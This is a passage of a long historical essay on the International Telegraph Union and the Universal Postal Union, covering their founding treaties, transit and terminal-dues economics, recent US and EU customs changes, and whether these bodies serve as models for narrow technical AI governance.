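# The Universal Postal Union (1874) as a model for narrow technical AI governance

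## What problem did the telegraph and postal unions solve, and what did their treaties say?

The Universal Postal Union (UPU) is the intergovernmental body for international mail. Twenty-two states founded it in Bern in 1874 as the General Postal Union, and it took its present name in 1878. Twenty states had founded the International Telegraph Union, or Telegraph Union, in Paris in 1865. It is now the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and both bodies are specialised agencies of the United Nations. Historians use the term "public international unions" for nineteenth-century bodies like these, through which governments jointly ran one technical service with a treaty, periodic conferences and a permanent bureau.

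Some writers on AI governance want a similarly modest body that coordinates technical rules and leaves wider regulation alone. Whether the telegraph and postal unions support that case depends first on what they did, which can be checked in their short founding treaties.

### Telegrams on paper, letters by the ship

In 1852 France and the Grand Duchy of Baden shared a telegraph station at Strasbourg, with one clerk from each side. When a telegram arrived from Paris, the French clerk wrote it out on a form and handed it across the table. The Baden clerk translated it into German and sent it on. ITU's *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements* describes this arrangement and a similar one at Oderberg, where Prussia and Austria shared a station and Austrian telegrams went first on even dates and Prussian ones on odd dates.

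Governments dealt with the problem piecemeal, through a growing number of treaties. Prussia had signed fifteen with other German states by the end of the 1840s. An Austro-German union followed in 1850 and a western European one, which included France, in 1855. By the early 1860s, a telegram could fall under the Stuttgart, Brussels or Bern convention, or several in turn, depending on its route, and the three conventions differed slightly.

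Letters had the same problem, with more money at stake. In 1873 an American posting a half-ounce letter to Australia could pay anything from 5 cents to $1.02, depending on which of six sea routes the letter took and the nationality of the ship (Wunderly, *UPU coordinates worldwide postal services*). *The Universal Postal Union (UPU)* (Avaria, 2024), a staff paper from the union's own bureau, describes a similar case, in which letters from Bavaria to the United States could take six routes and prices varied almost twentyfold. The Australian example is better evidence because Avaria does not give the underlying rates.

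Much of the spread came from transit charges, the fees a sending post pays a third country to carry its mail across that country. France sat in the middle of the busiest routes and used its position to charge high rates. Sending a letter from the United States to Italy in a sealed bag across France cost far more than sending one from Lille to Marseilles, according to *Projecting Power Overseas* (John, 2015). The French post used the surplus to keep domestic postage low and defended the practice as a transfer from rich to poor. The tangle of charges therefore arose partly by accident, from many separate bargains, and partly because it brought in income. Common technical rules could fix only the accidental part.

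### Paris, 1865

The French government called the telegraph conference, which lasted from 1 March to 17 May 1865. Britain was not invited, because private companies ran its telegraphs. Ambassadors and ministers signed the treaty, but the heads of the national telegraph services did most of the drafting, in a committee that met sixteen times and worked from a French text. According to *International Telegraph Conference Paris, 1865* (1965), an account in ITU's journal, the Swiss envoy proposed one vote per country because some countries had sent two experts and others one, and the conference agreed.

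The convention has 63 articles, which ITU's *Convention télégraphique internationale de Paris (1865) et Règlement de service international (1865)* reproduces in French. Its main technical choice was to adopt the Morse apparatus provisionally for international lines. The rest is largely about money and procedure. The franc became the common unit for tariffs. Telegrams sent by the same route between the same two member states cost the same wherever in either country they started or ended, whereas the older conventions had charged by zone. The minimum charge covered twenty words, and each further ten words, or part of ten, added half the minimum charge. A telegram of 45 words cost two and a half times the minimum. ITU calls the annexed table of charges the first publication of all terminal and transit rates in one place.

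Members of the telegraph union recognised everyone's right to use the international telegraph and promised to protect the secrecy of messages. They also kept the right to stop any private telegram that looked dangerous to the state or contrary to law, public order or morals. A government could suspend the whole service indefinitely if it told the others. Large states got special treatment on price. Russia had agreed to attend only if it could depart from the single tariff, and the final text let any country divide itself into two tariff areas. A member could leave on a year's notice.

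Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, the French foreign minister, told the delegates that they had met as "a veritable Peace Congress". *The Micro-politics of International Commissions* (2025), a study of the delegates' careers, identifies three other motives behind the conference: Prussia and Austria's contest for leadership in Germany, France's wish for a telegraph route through Russia to new colonies in South East Asia, and transit countries' income from passing messages on. The experts were hardly a neutral group of engineers. The chairman, the Viscount de Vougy, was a former army officer who owed his post to a cousin and had overseen the laying of a cable to Algeria. Austria's delegate had made his name studying grasshoppers and related insects, and Prussia's had run battlefield telegraphy in the war against Denmark the year before.

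Careers are weak evidence of what delegates wanted, and the same study concedes that their private reasons cannot be recovered. The Swiss papers are better evidence. Switzerland instructed its delegates to seek liberal terms for traffic but never to lose sight "of the interests of revenue". *Specialità svizzere* (Balbi, Fari and Richeri, 2013) explains why: the Swiss service would have run at a loss on domestic telegrams alone, and foreign messages in transit made up the difference. The original French invitation went only to states that had attended two conferences in 1858, which left out Austria. Swiss officials lobbied to include it. The head of the postal department warned his government that without Austria the network would centre on France and leave Switzerland at the edge, whereas including Austria would put Switzerland in the middle and increase its transit income. The Swiss wanted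 both a common system and a larger share of its proceeds, and saw no conflict between these aims.

The 1865 convention did not provide for a secretariat. The telegraph service of the country that had hosted the last conference handled proposed changes to the detailed regulations, which required the consent of every other service. The next conference, at Vienna in 1868, created a permanent bureau to gather and circulate information, which opened in Bern in 1869, according to ITU's *Foundations for international cooperation and communications*. One of its six tasks was to publish a journal in French. The first issue had eight pages, according to ITU's *About the collection*, and the journal drew 800 subscriptions in its first year. The Swiss government controlled the bureau directly, as Balbi and colleagues stress, and its head was a Swiss citizen until the Second World War.

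### The road to Bern

The postal services had tried to cooperate first, at a conference in Paris in May 1863. Fifteen countries, the source of 95 percent of the world's correspondence, sent representatives. In an August 1862 letter to the State Department, quoted by Wunderly, US Postmaster General Montgomery Blair had complained that the tangle of rules was causing "many embarrassments" in the foreign mails, and called for joint international action as the only remedy. John credits the idea to John Kasson, the American delegate, a former postal official newly elected to Congress. The American Civil War was in its third year, and in John's reading the conference also let Lincoln's government present itself abroad as the only legitimate government of the whole United States, including the rebel states.

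Kasson's main target was the transit charge. Édouard Vandal, who was both the French delegate and the chairman, left the room when it came up because his superiors had forbidden him even to discuss it. The delegates nevertheless agreed on thirty-one rules. These covered uniform accounting, metric weights and a maximum of 15 grams for a single letter, close to the half-ounce that Britain and the United States already used. Under one rule, the transit fee on a foreign letter should never exceed half the inland postage. But the rules were not binding, the delegates set up no permanent body, and prices still varied by route.

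John regards the outcome as a victory of ideas over interests, because the United States no longer had subsidised mail steamers to bargain with. That seems generous, since France and Britain gave up little by accepting a limit on transit fees that they remained free to ignore, and by John's own account the link between transit fees and domestic rates took more than a decade to establish. The less contested rules did better. Governments wrote them into bilateral treaties over the following years, and the 15-gram letter went into the treaty of 1874 unchanged.

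In 1868 Heinrich von Stephan, who directed the posts of the North German Confederation, proposed a congress to produce a binding treaty. His plan, as Wunderly summarises it, treated all the member countries as one territory, with uniform rates by weight and a single post collecting the charge on each item. By the end of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, von Stephan served a unified German Empire that had a single set of domestic postal rates, but rates for foreign mail were still confused. Bilateral diplomacy was no quicker than before. France and the United States had let an earlier postal treaty lapse, and they exchanged ratifications of a new one only in July 1874.

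The Swiss government, at Germany's urging, invited the postal powers to meet in Bern on 15 September 1874. The delegates signed the treaty on 9 October. Its opening lists twenty-one countries, but the usual figure is twenty-two because Austria and Hungary, listed as one, signed separately. France took part but did not sign with the others, who added a protocol under which the treaty would bind them even if France never joined.

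### The Treaty of Bern

The *Treaty Concerning the Formation of a General Postal Union* has twenty articles. Under Article 1 the members form "a single postal territory" for the exchange of correspondence, so that all of them count as one area for that purpose. Article 2 extends the rules to letters, postcards, printed matter, samples of goods, and legal and commercial papers. The rates and transit charges come in Articles 3, 4 and 10 (100 centimes made one franc):

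| | Letters | Printed matter, samples, business papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of weight | 15 grams | 50 grams |
| Standard rate per unit | 25 centimes | 7 centimes |
| Permitted range | 20 to 32 centimes | 5 to 11 centimes |
| Land transit, per kilogram | 2 francs | 25 centimes |
| Land transit of more than 750 km across one country, per kilogram | up to 4 francs | up to 50 centimes |
| Sea transit of more than 300 nautical miles, per kilogram | up to 6.50 francs | up to 50 centimes |

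Avaria's paper puts the letter limit at 50 grams, but that was the unit for printed matter. The two English versions of the treaty also describe the permitted range of rates differently. The American text allows it "as a measure of conversion", which suggests only rounding into local money, while "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Concerning the Formation of a General Postal Union* has "as a temporary measure". Both versions let a country depart from 25 centimes for monetary "or other requirements". The highest permitted rate was 1.6 times the lowest, which was uniform enough given that prices had previously varied twentyfold.

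Under the treaty, an unpaid letter cost the recipient double the prepaid rate of the destination country. Posts could add a surcharge of up to half the standard rate for mail that travelled more than 300 nautical miles by sea. Registration cost no more than it did for domestic mail, and if a registered item went missing, the post that lost it generally owed 50 francs. Senders used their own country's stamps, and nobody could charge the sender or recipient any further postage.

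Article 9 did away with most of the bookkeeping. Each post kept all the postage it collected and paid the receiving post nothing for delivery. The assumption was that a letter usually brings a reply, so that the work on each side would roughly balance. (Terminal dues, the payments for delivery that later became the union's main quarrel, date only from 1969.)

Transit was the exception, and Article 10, which covers it, is by far the longest in the treaty. It guaranteed the right of transit throughout the union, in sealed bags or loose, by the fastest route available. In return, the sending post paid the transit country by weight. Transit that was already free or cheaper stayed so. The tariff did not cover two lucrative routes, the Indian mail and the railway between New York and San Francisco.

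The International Office, soon known as the International Bureau, was the permanent secretariat. Under Article 15 it collected and published information, circulated proposals, helped with the transit accounts and gave an opinion on a dispute if the parties asked. The congress would choose one national postal administration to supervise it, and all the members shared the cost. Disputes over the treaty's meaning went to arbitration under Article 16. Each side picked a disinterested member, and the arbitrators decided by majority. If they tied, they chose another arbitrator.

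A congress was to meet at least every three years, with one vote for each country. The treaty came into force on 1 July 1875 for three years and then continued indefinitely, though any member could leave on a year's notice. Overseas countries could apply to join. Once the postal administrations that dealt with the applicant had agreed on terms, the other members had six weeks to object.

France signed on 3 May 1875, with conditions. It could delay its entry until 1 January 1876, and its transit payments would be based on the route the mail actually took, at the treaty's rates. The most far-reaching condition was that the treaty's tariffs could change only by a unanimous vote of the countries represented at the congress. This gave France, which had the most transit income to lose, a veto over further cuts.

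### One letter across a third country

Take a letter of exactly 15 grams from Amsterdam to the city of Luxembourg by way of Belgium, and suppose that all three countries charge the standard rate and that no cheaper transit arrangement was already in place. The sender buys 25 centimes' worth of Dutch stamps, and the Dutch post keeps the money. Belgium carries the letter less than 750 kilometres, so the Dutch post owes it 2 francs per kilogram:

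0.015 kg × 200 centimes = 3 centimes

The Dutch post is left with 22 centimes, and Luxembourg receives nothing for delivering the letter. When the reply goes back the same way, Luxembourg collects 25 centimes and pays Belgium 3, and the Dutch post receives nothing for delivering it.

On land, distance affected how much the transit country received but not what the sender paid. If a letter from Denmark to Switzerland crossed more than 750 kilometres of Germany, the German post could claim up to 4 francs per kilogram, or 6 centimes for the letter, and the Danish post would keep 19. A long sea passage could cost the sending post up to 9.75 centimes, but it could recover this by charging the sender a surcharge of up to 12.5 centimes.

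If the Amsterdam sender puts no stamp on the letter, Luxembourg collects 50 centimes from the recipient and keeps it. The Dutch post collects nothing but, as Article 10 is worded, still owes Belgium its 3 centimes.

The posts settled these sums by weighing their transit mail for two weeks at agreed times, rather than letter by letter. They based their accounts on the result until one of them asked for a revision. A single-rate letter could weigh up to 15 grams, so a lighter one still cost the sender 25 centimes but cost the sending post less than 3 centimes in transit.

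### What the union could not do

Article 14 left domestic postal law alone, including the price of a letter from one Dutch town to another. Members could also make closer arrangements among themselves. The treaty gave no one the power to inspect a post office or to fine, suspend or expel a member. If one postal administration overcharged another for transit, the bureau could give an opinion if both sides wanted one, and other administrations would then arbitrate. The treaty set no penalty for ignoring their decision.

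The union did not govern what people sent, either. Article 4 let each government refuse printed matter that broke its own publishing laws, much as the telegraph convention let governments stop telegrams. According to *The Universal Postal Union, 1874-1949*, postal standards dealt with the form of the mail, not its substance. Tworek and Müller, in their *Introduction* to a set of historical studies, find that the members of both unions agreed on technology and its management, but never on content or on how to regulate communications in wartime.

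The union set no rates outside its own territory. Article 11 left mail to non-members under existing separate conventions, whose charges were added to the union rate. The Australian colonies had not signed at Bern, so the price of the half-ounce letter from the United States to Australia, which could cost 5 cents or $1.02, still depended on those conventions.

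## Why has the postal union lasted, and what has strained it?

The Australian colonies joined at the Vienna congress of 1891, sharing one membership and one vote. Ravndal (2016), in *From an Inclusive to an Exclusive International Order*, counts 58 members in that year's convention and 63 delegations that signed at Rome in 1906. The union now has 192 member countries, but the increase overstates how far it has spread, because much of it came from empires breaking up. The French colonies, for example, together counted as one member in 1891. When they later joined as independent states, the union's rules already covered their territory.

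The union survived both world wars, though with an interruption. Its congresses soon fell behind the treaty's three-year timetable. The first gap was four years, later ones ran from six to nine, and after the Rome congress none met until 1920. War may have damaged the treaty less than it damaged the mail, because the members had never agreed on how to regulate wartime communications and so had few common rules to break. Marchand (2021), in *International Postal Governance*, dates the union's status as a specialised agency of the United Nations to 1948.

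### Explanations for its survival

In *Technical multilateralism and the Universal Postal Union*, an article from the union's own magazine, a head of delegation to several congresses attributes the union's durability to its narrow task, its use of postal experts instead of diplomats, and the harm a country would suffer if it were cut off. Regular revision of the rules may also have helped the union last.

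The narrow task clearly helped at the start. The treaty did not regulate domestic postage or the content of mail, so a country could join without changing its press laws. The delegate's call for members to "stick to our lane" fits functionalism, the theory that states cooperate best through separate bodies, each with one practical task. But the regional telegraph unions of 1850 and 1855 had equally narrow tasks, and neither survived. Looking only at the two unions that still exist makes anything they have in common look like a cause of survival.

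The claim that experts stayed out of politics is weaker. Postal officials wrote most of the rules, but they came with instructions and budgets, as the French delegate's exit over transit charges in 1863 had shown. They could also be shrewd politicians. In 1930 Britain's Foreign Office wanted a separate membership for Newfoundland, and the General Post Office objected. It warned that other members would see an "underhand" attempt to gain a vote and that Britain would lose influence. The postal officials were useful because they understood the union's politics better than the diplomats did.

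The best-supported explanation for the union's survival is that members have much to lose by being cut off. A country that left would lose its guaranteed right of transit and might have to bargain separately with 191 others. If every member had to do the same, they would need 18,336 bilateral agreements (192 × 191 ÷ 2). Membership becomes more useful as more countries join, and from 1878 a country could join simply by notifying the Swiss government. Membership also brought diplomatic standing. Ravndal recounts that Japan joined in 1877, during a dispute with Britain over British post offices on Japanese soil, partly to regain control of its own mail and to deal with Britain as a formal equal.

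Congresses could also fix rules that worked badly, at least when little money was at stake. In 1876 the members held a special conference to admit British India and the French colonies, found this way of admitting members cumbersome, and replaced it two years later. A simple majority could decide most questions, but a decision bound a government only once that government had ratified it, and governments could enter reservations, so a country that lost a vote seldom had to choose between obeying and leaving. Payment rules changed far more slowly. The rule that each postal service kept the postage it collected and paid nothing to other services for delivering its mail lasted ninety-five years.

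### Who counted as a country

The union's treaties used the word "countries" rather than "states", which mattered because many members were not fully sovereign. Ravndal's table classes 35 of the 58 members in 1891 as sovereign states, eight as colonies or groups of colonies, and fifteen as somewhere in between. The fifteen included Norway, whose foreign relations Sweden conducted; Egypt and Tunisia, both under European protection; and the Kingdom of Hawaii. They had little in common except that they ran their own postal services.

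Douglas Howland, in a 2015 study on which Ravndal builds, saw the union's membership as a striking alternative to an order of great powers and sovereign states, because colonies, vassals and semi-sovereign states were members in their own right. This holds up better for Norway than for the colonies, because colonial powers used their colonies' seats to gain extra votes. The British Foreign Office dismissed the French colonies' votes as "mere pocket votes" and insisted that British dominions such as Canada were independent, but the British and dominion delegations cooperated extensively before and during congresses.

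Between the wars, small states without colonies, led by the Latin American countries, began to object to colonial votes. At the Cairo congress of 1934, Argentina proposed that only sovereign states should vote, and that in doubtful cases the test should be whether a country kept diplomats abroad. Colombia would have let a colony or dominion vote if it had its own parliament. Britain supported abolishing colonial votes because its dominions had become ordinary members in 1924, which left it with 52 colonies and no colonial vote, while eight other countries held fourteen. When abolition failed, the British delegation reserved the right to demand equal treatment later.

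After 1945 sovereign equality gradually replaced the old system, as colonies became independent and took up membership as states. Ravndal follows the final stage most closely in the ITU, the postal union's sister body. At the ITU's 1973 conference, the newly independent countries, with Latin American and Soviet-bloc support, removed the colonial territories from the list of members and expelled Rhodesia. They also shut South Africa and Portugal out of the ITU's activities in protest at their colonial policies. Britain, France and the United States argued for keeping the territories as members.

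At the postal union's Vienna congress in 1891, the president told the British delegate that if South Africa wanted a vote as a condition of joining, the congress would have to agree, because completing the union came first. The South African government's policies played no part in this reasoning, whereas in 1973 they determined the ITU's decision on the country's participation.

Most of the postal union's daily work is non-political, but deciding who may vote is not. Telegraph delegates faced this question at Rome in 1871, when Britain demanded one vote for itself and another for India. Several delegates replied that this was a political question, on which a technical conference had no authority, and the conference ended up accepting the British government's decision. The unions kept politics out of their conferences by taking governments' political choices as given, which worked only as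 long as the other members were willing to accept those choices.

### Terminal dues

Money was a harder test. Free delivery of each other's letters was fair only while traffic roughly balanced. Suppose that postage is 25 centimes and delivery costs the receiving post 10. Post A sends post B 1,000 letters and receives 4,000. Leaving aside all other costs, the accounts look like this:

| | Post A | Post B |
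|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Postage collected | 250 francs | 1,000 francs |
| Cost of delivering the other's letters | 400 francs | 100 francs |
| Balance without terminal dues | −150 francs | 900 francs |
| Terminal dues on 3,000 surplus letters at 10 centimes | +300 francs | −300 francs |
| Balance with terminal dues | 150 francs | 600 francs |

Without terminal dues, post A loses money even though all its customers have paid, and it loses more with every extra letter B's customers send. With terminal dues, each post is left with 15 centimes for every letter its own customers send.

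By Marchand's account, Italy routinely delivered far more foreign mail than it sent, which left its postal system chronically short of money. The union did not introduce terminal dues until 1969. Under that system, when two countries exchanged mail, the postal service that sent more by weight paid the other for the difference.

A single rate works only if postal services have similar delivery costs. At 10 centimes, a service that can deliver a letter for 5 makes a profit, while one that needs 20 makes a loss. The logistics writer David Morris, whom Marchand quotes, counts the United States and the United Kingdom among the low-cost countries that gained from the early system. Weight was also a crude measure of work, since ten 100-gram packets weigh the same as a single one-kilogram packet but may require ten deliveries.

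In 1999 the members voted to vary the rates by national wealth, measured partly by income per head. "Transition" countries, such as India and China, would pay far less per kilogram than "target" countries, such as the United States and Germany. In the example, if B pays 4 centimes a letter while A still pays 10, B owes 160 francs for its 4,000 letters and A owes 100 francs for its 1,000. A receives a net 60 francs and ends the year 90 francs short.

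The low rates granted to poorer countries' posts led to a trade dispute because they also applied to small packets of goods. A seller in China could send an order to an American customer cheaply, while an American competitor paid domestic postage. In a 2015 submission to the US State Department, the postal analyst Jim Campbell estimated the discount from equivalent domestic postage at 25 percent, a figure he thought was "probably substantially understated".

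The US Postal Service itself lost less from terminal dues than the argument suggested. Marchand cites an estimate of about $70 million a year in losses on inbound mail from transition countries. The service lost $9.2 billion in fiscal year 2020, so $70 million would be less than one percent of its deficit. American sellers may well have lost more than the Postal Service did, but Marchand found few estimates of the wider distortion.

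### The American notice of withdrawal

In October 2018 the Trump administration gave notice that the United States would leave the union unless it could charge more for inbound mail from transition countries. Members met in an extraordinary congress in September 2019, when the year's notice had almost run out, and agreed that the United States and other countries could "self-declare" their rates, meaning each post could set its own charge for delivering foreign mail. Marchand, relying on a CNBC report, adds that this depended on a payment to the UPU of $40 million a year. That figure may be unreliable, since it is more than half of the $70 million that the Postal Service was supposedly losing.

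The United States threatened to leave the union but stayed. The episode supports the idea that leaving hurts the country that leaves, but it also shows that leaving hurts other members. The threat carried weight because other countries' postal services had a great deal of mail bound for American addresses. Italy had a similar complaint under the original treaty and got relief only with the 1969 reform.

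Marchand, then a law student, regarded the settlement as a symptom of bad governance. He warned that if many target countries declared their own rates, international pricing would return to the bilateral bargaining that preceded the Treaty of Bern. That seems overstated, because a postal service that announces one delivery charge for every country is not negotiating with each of them, and the right of transit does not depend on the charge.

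His complaints about how the union sets prices are more persuasive. National posts do not disclose how they calculate their costs, so the union uses income per head instead, which does not directly measure the cost of delivering a packet. Only governments vote, and only the designated national posts can use terminal dues, so a private carrier may be unable to match the price of the post it competes with. Congresses set the rates every four years, although the number of parcels worldwide roughly tripled between 2013 and 2019.

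Marchand proposes requiring postal services to publish their cost assumptions, holding the union's congress every year, and giving private companies observer status at first and perhaps a limited vote later. To enforce disclosure, he suggests the union could suspend members or withhold cooperation on mail security. Suspension is an odd penalty for a union meant to reach everyone, because it would punish people who write to the suspended country as well as those who live there.

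The union has since moved towards his position on pricing. STAT Times' *UPU targets US postal volume collapse as Dubai summit begins* describes a plan put to the 2025 congress in Dubai that would base payments between posts on the number and content of items and on self-declared rates. In effect, the plan would turn the American exception into a general method. Extraordinary congresses in 2019 and 2023 also partly filled the four-year gaps between regular congresses. Private carriers have gained less over the period. The delegate who wrote in the union's magazine still describes a network of 192 designated postal operators, and lists the loss of mail to "commercial channels" among its problems.

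### Customs and the fall in mail

While the congress was preparing to settle what posts owed one another, a customs rule stopped much of the mail to the United States. Many countries charge no duty on imports below a certain value, called the *de minimis* threshold. According to slides from UPU's *Special Meeting on de minimis trends and their implications* (2025), an executive order of 30 July 2025 cut the American threshold from $800 to zero. The change took effect for small parcels on 29 August, giving posts thirty days to prepare for duties on items that had entered free.

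Tech.co's *Parcel Traffic Falls By Over 80% As De Minimis Ends* reports a UPU statement of 6 September that postal traffic to the United States had fallen 81 percent from a week earlier. Many postal operators had stopped accepting packages because they could not yet meet the new customs requirements. According to Fortune's *Postal traffic to U.S. plunges 70% for a full 5 weeks*, the union's figures showed that traffic was still down 70.7 percent as of 3 October, and 88 of the 192 members had suspended some or all services to the country in September.

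No country had left the union, and the treaty rights remained in force. The United States had used a power over imports that the union never had. This counts against the view that countries keep the mail moving to avoid being cut off, since Washington accepted a near-standstill in the mail to collect duty and close the exemption.

The UPU wrote to the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to express its concern, and held a special meeting on the subject during the Dubai congress. Its product plan for the coming years included services that let the sender pay the duty in advance. The International Post Corporation, an association of posts, ran its own duty-paid service, which helped members keep up their exports to the United States, according to IPC (2026). At Dubai, the UPU's members still valued the union enough to keep its raised budget ceiling for 2026–2029, while much of the UN system,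 as UPU noted, faced financial constraints.

The European Union followed with a flat duty of €3 on each category of item in a small parcel from abroad, an interim measure that took effect on 1 July 2026 and is due to run until 1 July 2028, according to the UPU's *Newsletter on postal regulation nº 2* (2026). Because the duty depends on what is in the parcel, postal operators must now know its contents as well as its weight and destination.

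Customs changes hurt a postal business that was already growing more slowly than the wider economy. In the UPU's *How diversification and multilateralism can drive postal growth*, the union's lead economist, José Anson, reports a 75 percent rise in world output since 2006 but only a 4 percent rise in postal revenue. He mainly blames business models and regulations that kept postal services from adapting.

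The union published *State of the Postal Sector 2026* on 9 October. Its figures, as given in Post & Parcel's *UPU* (2026), show that inflation-adjusted postal revenue fell for a third year running, from $606 billion in 2021 to $563.4 billion in 2024, a drop of 7 percent. Postal operators still dominate the rapidly declining letter market but are losing ground in growing markets such as parcels. Measures of the network's general health improved in 2025, but resilience to economic shocks fell in five of the six regions. According to UPU's *All Publications*, the report concludes that the sector's problems are structural, not temporary.

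International volumes on a typical route also fell by 9.8 percent in the twelve months to July 2026, while total recorded shipments rose by 21.1 percent, according to Arete News' *U.N. postal agency warns tariffs and conflict shrink global delivery routes* (2026). This can happen when a few busy routes grow quickly while most others shrink. The fall on the typical route is worrying for a union founded to connect every country with every other, despite the growth in total shipments.

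According to UPU's *Press Releases*, the union's Director General, Masahiko Metoki, warned on 30 October 2026 that rapid and uncoordinated customs changes threatened the universal postal service and could shut small businesses out of cross-border trade. He appealed to governments to coordinate. The union's congress can change what postal services pay each other, but it has no vote on import duties.

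## Who cites the two unions in debates about AI, and for what kind of body?

A body with no say over import duties may still appeal to people who want governments to agree on something about AI soon. Their argument, written out as premises and a conclusion, is roughly this:

1. States with opposed politics still agree on technical rules that all of them need, as France and Germany did on postage within four years of making peace.
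2. They agree most easily when a body has one narrow task, experts do the drafting, and nobody has the power to license or inspect.
3. AI needs some rules of this kind, such as shared definitions, test methods and formats for reporting incidents.
4. An international AI body should therefore start with those rules and an expert staff, and leave licensing and inspection out.

The writers who come closest to this argument each make only part of it. Some take the first premise from telegraph history, while others reach the conclusion without using any history.

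The second premise also conflates a narrow task with weak powers. The postal treaty covered only mail, but it fixed prices that bound every member. A forum that discussed every aspect of AI but bound nobody would have a broad task and weak powers.

### Functionalism

The argument is a version of functionalism, which is much older than AI. Leonard Woolf wrote *International Government* (1916) for the Fabian Society, a British socialist group. He argued that the public international unions, including the postal union, proved that governments already ran some of their affairs jointly and had given up a little independence to do so. The political scientist David Mitrany turned this observation into a programme in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He distrusted plans for a world federation, which would have to settle constitutional questions before doing anything useful. He wanted governments to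 set up a separate agency for each practical need, such as shipping or aviation, and to add more as needs arose.

Mitrany thought each of these agencies should have whatever powers its task required. On that view, a body meant to stop states from building a forbidden AI system needs inspectors, but a body that compares methods of testing AI does not. Functionalism therefore supports the narrow task in the second premise better than it supports the lack of powers.

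The First World War is the obvious difficulty for functionalists, since the great powers had by then exchanged mail under one treaty for almost forty years. Functionalists reply that the unions covered only a small part of what governments cared about and were not set up to keep the peace. Woolf, writing during the war, did not rely on them for this either, since his book also proposed an international court and council to settle disputes. Mitrany hoped that, with enough agencies, war would disrupt too much of ordinary life to be worth starting.

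This reply saves the theory but makes any single agency look less important. If only a dense web of agencies can restrain governments, one body that sets test methods for AI will not restrain them much. Its supporters can reasonably promise useful test methods, but not that agreeing on them will lead the United States and China to agree on anything harder.

### The telegraph as a precedent

Jovan Kurbalija, director of the diplomatic training organisation DiploFoundation, comes closest to the first premise. In *What Can We Learn From 160 Years of Tech Diplomacy at ITU?*, written for CircleID on the anniversary in 2025, he describes the ITU as "born out of pragmatism, not idealism", because clerks had to copy out telegrams at every border. He likewise argues that without international accords, services such as Netflix and ChatGPT would hit "digital walls at every frontier".

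ChatGPT is a poor example because it spread around the world on existing internet standards, with no AI treaty in force. Where people cannot use it, a government or OpenAI has usually chosen to block it. Kurbalija's broader claim that digital services depend on shared standards and rules is easier to accept, but he does not propose an AI body to write them.

Kurbalija also gives an example that counts against the idea that a shared need is enough to make countries adopt common rules. The United States resisted international radio rules for a decade, then adopted them within months of the *Titanic* sinking in 1912, though ships had needed common rules just as much before the disaster. He thinks a similar crisis may not be far off for AI.

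Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability*, make more use of the telegraph. Their subject is interoperability, the ability of separately built systems, or separately written rules, to work together. They describe a problem of too many rules. Their longer report, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025), which Google's charitable arm funded, cites a catalogue of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI, and companies are unsure which to follow. The telegraph is part of one of four case studies. The other three cover the definition of nanomaterials, the European Union's environmental data rules and the design of the internet.

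Faveri and colleagues count the 1865 telegraph convention as a success because delegates agreed on common standards before incompatible systems became entrenched. The timing was less favourable than they suggest, because the delegates in Paris were merging three existing conventions as much as preventing new ones.

They treat the First World War as the telegraph union's failure. Britain cut Germany's undersea cables and in 1917 intercepted the Zimmermann telegram, a secret German message whose exposure helped bring the United States into the war. They conclude that AI frameworks should "assume that trust breakdowns are inevitable" and rely on verification instead of goodwill. Verification is a poor fit for a body that has no power to check anything, although they have in mind standards for audits and risk assessment, not an international inspectorate. The lesson may be right for AI, but the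 cables are weak evidence for it, because Germany could tell without an inspector that Britain had cut them.

Their internet case raises a different problem for intergovernmental bodies. In the 1980s and 1990s, two designs for connecting computers competed. The Open Systems Interconnection model came out of a formal, top-down process in which the ITU's standards committee took part. TCP/IP came from engineers who preferred "rough consensus and running code", and it won even though the official design had a narrow task and expert drafters.

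In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, an essay published by RWTH Aachen University, the University of Vienna historian Elisabeth Röhrlich begins the history of international technology regulation with the Telegraph Union in 1865, but her main subject is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). She concludes that history offers lessons but no blueprints, which is a reason for caution about postal analogies as well as nuclear ones.

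Writers on AI seldom mention the postal union. It does not appear in the essays by Kurbalija and Röhrlich or in the article by Faveri and colleagues. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies, 35 institutions commonly cited as models, and 24 more that they thought deserved attention. Their discussion of the seven types of institution covers the World Trade Organization, the ozone treaties and the body that writes international food standards, but not the postal union. It mentions the ITU only in passing, once as an existing agency that might adapt to AI and once as an overlooked example of a norm-setting body.

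The head of delegation who praised "technical multilateralism" in the UPU's magazine in 2026 was defending the general model and did not propose an AI body. Few writers therefore make the postal version of the argument. Several use the telegraph version but do not go as far as its conclusion.

The review contains some support for the first premise from AI itself. Maas and Villalobos quote the researcher von Ingersleben, who found that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards in transnational standards organisations. Their governments are much less willing to collaborate on ethical standards in international organisations. This evidence is more relevant than anything from 1865, but it also suggests that experts can do much of the work without a new intergovernmental body.

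### Nabil's case for existing agencies

Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes a fuller case for narrow mandates in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*. He argues against a single global AI agency and for separate AI programmes within existing UN agencies. He does not base this case on the two unions, but he includes the ITU among those agencies and says it could do more on technical standards.

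One reason is that he doubts a single agency could handle autonomous weapons, facial recognition and poor countries' access to AI, which belong to arms control, human rights and development respectively. Members of a general agency would also struggle to agree on priorities, because experts still dispute the long-term risks of AI, whereas governments broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous. He also thinks inspection on the IAEA's model fits AI badly, because nuclear power depends on reactors, fissile material and often secret knowledge, while many private companies and universities can obtain the data and algorithms for AI.

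Nabil's own evidence shows that governments can disagree even on a narrow subject. In 2023 the UN General Assembly took up its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which only stressed the need to understand and address the problem. Five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and eight abstained, including China and Israel. Nabil infers that a broad agency would do even worse. That is plausible, but the vote also suggests that agreement depends on whether a subject touches on military power, which a narrow subject can do as easily as a broad one. Nabil seems to accept this, since he advises the UN to start with non-military uses, where governments are less divided.

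Nabil applied the same approach to two new UN bodies in a 2025 submission, *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role*. He wrote that the scientific panel should inform governments without prescribing policy, and report any disagreements among scientists. The Global Dialogue should host debate and not aim for binding rules, which the UN cannot enforce. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat could coordinate the rest. He does allow for agreed guidelines on narrow topics where consensus is realistic. Under his proposal, the UN would write fewer common rules than the postal union did in its first treaty.

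### Agencies that inspect

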